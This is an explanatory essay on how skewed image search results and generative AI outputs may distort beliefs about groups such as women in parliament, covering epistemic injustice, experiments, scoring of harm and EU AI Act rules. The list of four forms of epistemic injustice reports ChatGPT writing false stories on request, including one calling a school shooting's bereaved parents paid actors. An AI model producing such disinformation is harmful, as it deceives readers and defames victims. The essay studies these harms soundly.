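The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for wrongs that concern knowledge and understanding. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) summarises the two kinds. In testimonial injustice, listeners give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against the speaker's identity. The paper's example is Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about foul-smelling tap water before academic researchers found lead in it. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts people need to understand an experience or explain it to others. Transgender people have often faced this where few people understood that gender can vary.

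A viewer who comes to think that women hold 27 percent of the seats instead of 30 has not suffered either injustice. Nor have women politicians, as long as people still believe what they say. Testimonial injustice would occur if the pictures made listeners doubt a woman who says she is a member of parliament, or trust a page of results over her description of her own workplace. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed argue that when an algorithm is involved, testimonial injustice requires people to give the algorithm too much credibility as well as giving the speaker too little. Researchers could test this by showing people a skewed page and then asking how much they believe a woman's statement about her job. None of the picture experiments described so far did this.

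Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed identify four forms of epistemic injustice in generative AI:

- A model repeats prejudices from its training data. In a test by the company NewsGuard, ChatGPT went along with 80 of 100 requests for false stories, including one that called the grieving parents of a school shooting's victims paid actors.
- People deliberately use a model to discredit a group, as when users of the forum 4chan made racist images with Microsoft's image generator.
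- A model misrepresents experiences that it has no grasp of. The generator Midjourney produced group selfies in which Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors had the same broad, modern American smile.
- A model gives some people worse information because of their language or identity. GPT-3.5 reported more deaths from the same Israeli airstrikes when researchers asked in Arabic than when they asked in Hebrew.

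The fourth form is the most relevant to personalised exposure, because two users can end up with different facts about the same event. But almost all of these examples are of system outputs. NewsGuard's test shows what ChatGPT would write on request in early 2023, but not whether any reader then trusted a bereaved parent less.

These theories suggest that a changed belief counts as epistemic harm to the viewer if it leaves them less accurate, or surer of something false, for long enough to matter. It contributes to an epistemic injustice only if it also reduces someone's credibility or makes their experience harder to understand. A page of results that causes neither could still do representational harm by damaging a group's standing in other ways.

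### Harm that people feel

People can also find an output hurtful without changing their minds. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguish "pragmatic" harm, which is a measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards a group, from "experiential" harm, which is feeling bad.

The researchers tested for pragmatic harm by asking 600 people to imagine that a page of search results was their own phone's photo album. Some saw a search for "oven" that had wrongly returned pictures of women. Others saw men wrongly returned for "oven", or women wrongly returned for a neutral object such as "bowl". The researchers then measured participants' beliefs and attitudes, and had them tag and caption pictures. They found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

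The result is consistent with the shifts in estimated shares, because the errors concerned household objects and gave no information about who holds a job. It suggests that a few minutes of stereotyped errors won't noticeably change what people already think about women.

The errors did bother people. On a scale from 0 to 9, women rated stereotypical errors 1.06 points more harmful than neutral ones, while men's ratings hardly differed. In a larger study of 300 people that also included clothes and cosmetics, women rated errors that reinforced stereotypes 0.25 points worse than errors that violated them, and men rated them 0.34 points better, so the overall difference was close to zero. Men particularly disliked it when the software wrongly detected something like lipstick on a man.

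Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that designers should give less weight to such reactions if they come from anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people. That may be right, but it is a moral judgement that can't be derived from the ratings. Felt harm also isn't directly connected to accuracy, so it makes sense to report it separately from errors in belief.

Researchers cannot safely rely on their own intuitions either. In another of the studies, most participants saw a gender stereotype in only 13 of 80 everyday objects. Nobody saw one in a keyboard, although earlier researchers had treated a link between keyboards and men as a stereotype.

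### Accuracy or parity?

The right benchmark for a belief about women's share of seats in a parliament is their actual share. Someone who thinks women hold half the seats when they hold 30 percent is wrong. But the actual share doesn't settle what a search engine ought to show.

The best argument for accuracy is that people need to know about an inequality before they can object to it. If a page of image results showing equal numbers of men and women convinces a voter that women already hold half the seats, the voter may see no reason to support a quota. Katzman and colleagues raise a similar worry that forcing different groups to receive the same mix of tags can deny that belonging to a group affects people's lives, which they describe as a form of erasure.

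Supporters of parity can answer that accurate pictures may help preserve the existing imbalance. If few women sit in parliament, few appear in the results, and girls who search may conclude that politics is not for them. Rohrbach and colleagues describe this cycle and suggest that a lack of role models in search results could discourage future candidates.

There is some evidence for the first step. Vlasceanu and Amodio found, in 37 countries and later in 52, that Google's results for "person" showed a larger share of men in countries with more gender inequality on a global index, with correlations of about 0.5. But about half of all people are women, so accurate results for "person" would also be equal. The mostly male results were neither, so they aren't evidence that accurate pictures entrench inequality.

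An accurate page also can't lower an accurate estimate. Someone who thinks women hold 30 percent of the seats and sees 30 percent has no reason to change their mind. If accurate pictures do entrench inequality, they must do so in another way, such as by making some viewers feel that they don't belong. Supporters of parity can accept this and point to the Indian villages where more women stood for office after a quota had put women in charge, though those villagers saw real officeholders rather than a page that overstates women's share of seats.

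In Rohrbach's experiments, participants who saw balanced pages slightly overestimated women's share on average, and in the September experiment they also slightly overestimated the shares of nonwhite politicians and nonwhite women. This is weak evidence that parity misleads people, so it only weakly supports the case for accuracy. In August the average overestimate was 0.09 percentage points, although individual guesses varied enough that roughly half of the participants must have guessed too high. Their first estimates had been about 3 points too low, so a page that greatly overrepresented women brought the average closer to the truth. In September nobody gave a first estimate, so participants may have held those overestimates before they saw the pages.

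One page of results is also a limited test. If people learn from pictures, a user who saw only balanced pages for years would come to believe that women hold close to half the seats. A supporter of parity could reply that the search engine should print the actual figure above the pictures, but none of the experiments above tested whether viewers would use that figure.

The wording of the query may matter more than either accuracy or parity, as with Gemini's pictures of soldiers. Accuracy seems the better standard when the query names a parliament, while the case for varied results is stronger when it is just "a politician". Parity is also hard to put into practice, as Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledge, because it could apply to gender, race, ethnicity and religion, and ten pictures can't balance them all. They suggest that search engines adopt open, negotiable benchmarks tied to real-world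 figures.

### Scoring a page

A score for epistemic harm should start with how wrong people are before and after they see a page. If the benchmark is the true share and *w* is the weight on the images, then

new error = (1 − *w*) × old error + *w* × skew.

The new error is *w* × skew for someone who starts with the right figure, but for everyone else it depends on their starting figure. The table compares the page that has a skew of minus 10 points with an accurate one for 1,000 imaginary viewers, using a *w* of 0.27 from the experiments on legislatures.

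| Viewers | Estimate before | Error before (points) | Error after a page showing 20% women | Error after a page showing 30% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30% | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 300 | 42% | 12 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| 300 | 22% | 8 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Average | 31.2% | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |

The skewed page makes 700 of the 1,000 viewers less accurate, yet the average error falls from 6.0 to 5.5 points because the viewers who thought women held 42 percent improve by more in total than the others worsen. The skewed page also reduces their error more than the accurate page does. This could realistically happen, since Americans in Clark and Rogers's survey overestimated women's share of Congress by an average of 12 points.

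The skewed page is still harmful. Although it reduces the average error by about half a point compared with showing no page, it leaves people about 1.1 points further from the truth than an accurate page would. The comparison with an accurate page is usually fairer, because a search engine has to show something. Deliberately skewing results as a correction wouldn't make sense either, because the same page moves people who already guess too low further from the truth.

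A score based on the average belief, rather than the average error, can greatly overstate the harm. Rohrbach's skewed page in August lowered the average estimate by about 11 points compared with the balanced page, but people in both groups were often wrong. If their estimates followed a bell curve with the spread that Rohrbach and colleagues report, a typical person was about 13 points from the truth after the skewed page and 9 points after the balanced one, so the skewed page added only about 4 points of error per person.

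**Confidence.** Someone who guesses 22 percent and someone who would bet on it are equally wrong, but the second person is more likely to act on the belief and less likely to check it. Researchers can measure this by asking for a probability, such as the chance that women hold at least a quarter of the seats, and scoring the answer with

penalty = (stated probability − truth)²,

where truth is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. In the example it is true. Suppose one of the viewers who guessed 22 percent was unsure at first and gave a probability of 50 percent, for a penalty of 0.25. The page seems to confirm the guess, and the viewer now says 10 percent, for a penalty of 0.81. The estimate itself has moved by only half a point, so a score that ignored confidence would miss nearly all of the harm.

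An error that lasts a month should count for more than one that lasts an hour. If the extra error of 1.1 points halves every day, it adds up to about 1.6 point-days per person. If it halves every 30 days, the total is about 47 point-days. Nobody knows the real rate, so the score could be off by a factor of 30 for this reason alone.

Multiplying the average error by the number of viewers treats a 1-point error in a million people as equal to a 10-point error in 100,000, which is a value judgement. Chien and Danks note that a tiny drop in each person's chance of applying for a job may not need fixing for any one of them, but could add up to a serious loss for a group. But one person may also be badly discouraged without any visible change in the group's average. A report should therefore give the number of people with large errors as well as the total.

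**Spread across groups.** The total can hide differences between groups, as it did when women and men reacted in opposite ways to misplaced lipstick. Researchers should score each group of viewers separately. They should also distinguish viewers from the people in the pictures, as *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) does, because a viewer's false belief can harm someone else, such as a woman who loses a nomination as a result.

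Separate figures for error, hurt feelings and bad decisions would be more useful than a single combined number. There is no agreed way to weigh a point of error against a point on a distress scale or a lost job, and separate figures would let readers apply their own weights.

### What real results might do

In Rohrbach's first audit, the image results for the US Senate showed 5.8 percentage points fewer women than the Senate had. The experiment on familiar jobs gives a *w* of 0.07, and the ones on legislatures give about 0.27. For a person who starts with the right figure, the predicted shift is therefore

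0.07 × 5.8 = 0.4 points, up to

0.27 × 5.8 = 1.6 points.

The Senate has 100 members, so this person would underestimate the number of women by between less than one senator and about two. If we include the uncertainty in the measured skew, the range widens to between almost zero and 3.1 points.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- The weight is the same for a small skew as for the 40-point difference between the pages in the experiment. If people discount pages that look implausible, a subtle skew could have a larger weight.
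- The first few pictures have the same mix as the 75 that the audit collected. Most users probably look at only the top rows.
- Users get something close to the average page, although the second audit found that results for the Senate varied a great deal between browsers.
- The experiments measured real changes in belief. If some participants were guessing what the researchers wanted, the true weight is lower.

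A shift of this size would hardly change people's average accuracy. If estimates were centred on the truth and spread as widely as they were after Rohrbach's balanced page, lowering them all by 1.6 points would increase the average error by less than 0.1 points, because nearly as many estimates would move closer to the truth as would move away from it. But estimates would then be too low on average, so the errors would no longer cancel out in public opinion.

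The effect on political judgements would probably be even smaller. Judging by Rohrbach's August experiment, a 1.6-point drop in the estimate would lower women's perceived electability by about 0.02 points on the 11-point scale, assuming the link between the two is causal.

Repeated searches could make the shift larger. If viewers learn from every new picture and forget nothing, ten pages with the same skew would lower the estimate by 2.5 to 4.6 points. The shift could never exceed 5.8 points, because even viewers who believed the pictures completely would only adopt the displayed share. Ten pages of ten pictures without repeats would need all 100 senators, so real pages would soon repeat the famous ones and viewers would learn less. If each shift fades before the next search, the effect stays at 0.4 to 1.6 points however often people search.

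The Senate is also one of the worse cases for women among the well-known chambers. The same calculation predicts that people will overestimate the share of women in the 21 chambers whose image results showed significantly more women than they had. Image generators could have larger effects. The most recent Stable Diffusion model in Gupta and Brown's audit underrepresented women by 20 percentage points across 20 jobs, which implies a shift in beliefs of 1.4 points at a weight of 0.07 and 5.4 points at 0.27.

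### What evaluations and EU rules ask for

Most tests for representational harm examine an AI system's outputs, as the five kinds of measurement above do. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* draws on interviews with 12 people whose job is to evaluate systems based on language models. They often couldn't use even the published tests of this kind, either because the tests didn't measure what they cared about or because of practical and institutional obstacles.

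The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the code is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. An ordinary image search engine or a small image generator would probably fall outside that chapter. Very large search engines have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

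*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists four risks that companies must always assess. One is harmful manipulation, which includes the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations. A search page that happens to show too few women isn't strategic, so it would be hard to class as manipulation. The definition of deception is broader, covering "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". Read literally, that could include a generator that always draws chief executives as men. But the examples in the definition are about models that evade oversight, which suggests that it wasn't meant to cover such a generator.

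Skewed pictures fit better under a different part of the chapter. It lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can create systemic risk, and non-discrimination among the areas where companies should look for risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must look beyond the four specified risks to others, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could therefore decide that biased pictures pose a systemic risk, but the risk would also have to be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. Older and simpler generators produce the same skew, so a company could argue that the first condition isn't met.

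The chapter's standards for evaluating models mainly concern the model itself. Evaluations must be rigorous and reproducible, and their results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. They may cover a model's "effects" as well as its capabilities and tendencies, which allows experiments on users, but the standards don't specifically require measuring what users believe. The rules on serious incidents cover deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, major cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure. They don't cover a 1-point error about the Senate, no matter how many people share it.

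The AI Act has started to recognise psychological harm, but Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that it lacks the definitions regulators would need to apply the idea. A definition based on beliefs would need evidence from users, but Chien and Danks warn that surveying people after every interaction would annoy them and bias the results, since those who reply may differ from those who don't. They suggest watching for changes in behaviour instead, but also argue that behaviour is an unreliable sign of what people think. Behaviour alone therefore couldn't show that a belief had become less accurate.

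A regulator could ask for a more limited test when a company launches a widely used image feature. The company would randomly vary the mix of people shown to a few thousand consenting users, then ask them a week later for an estimate and how sure they are. This would measure the error, the confidence and some of the persistence in the score, without surveying other users.
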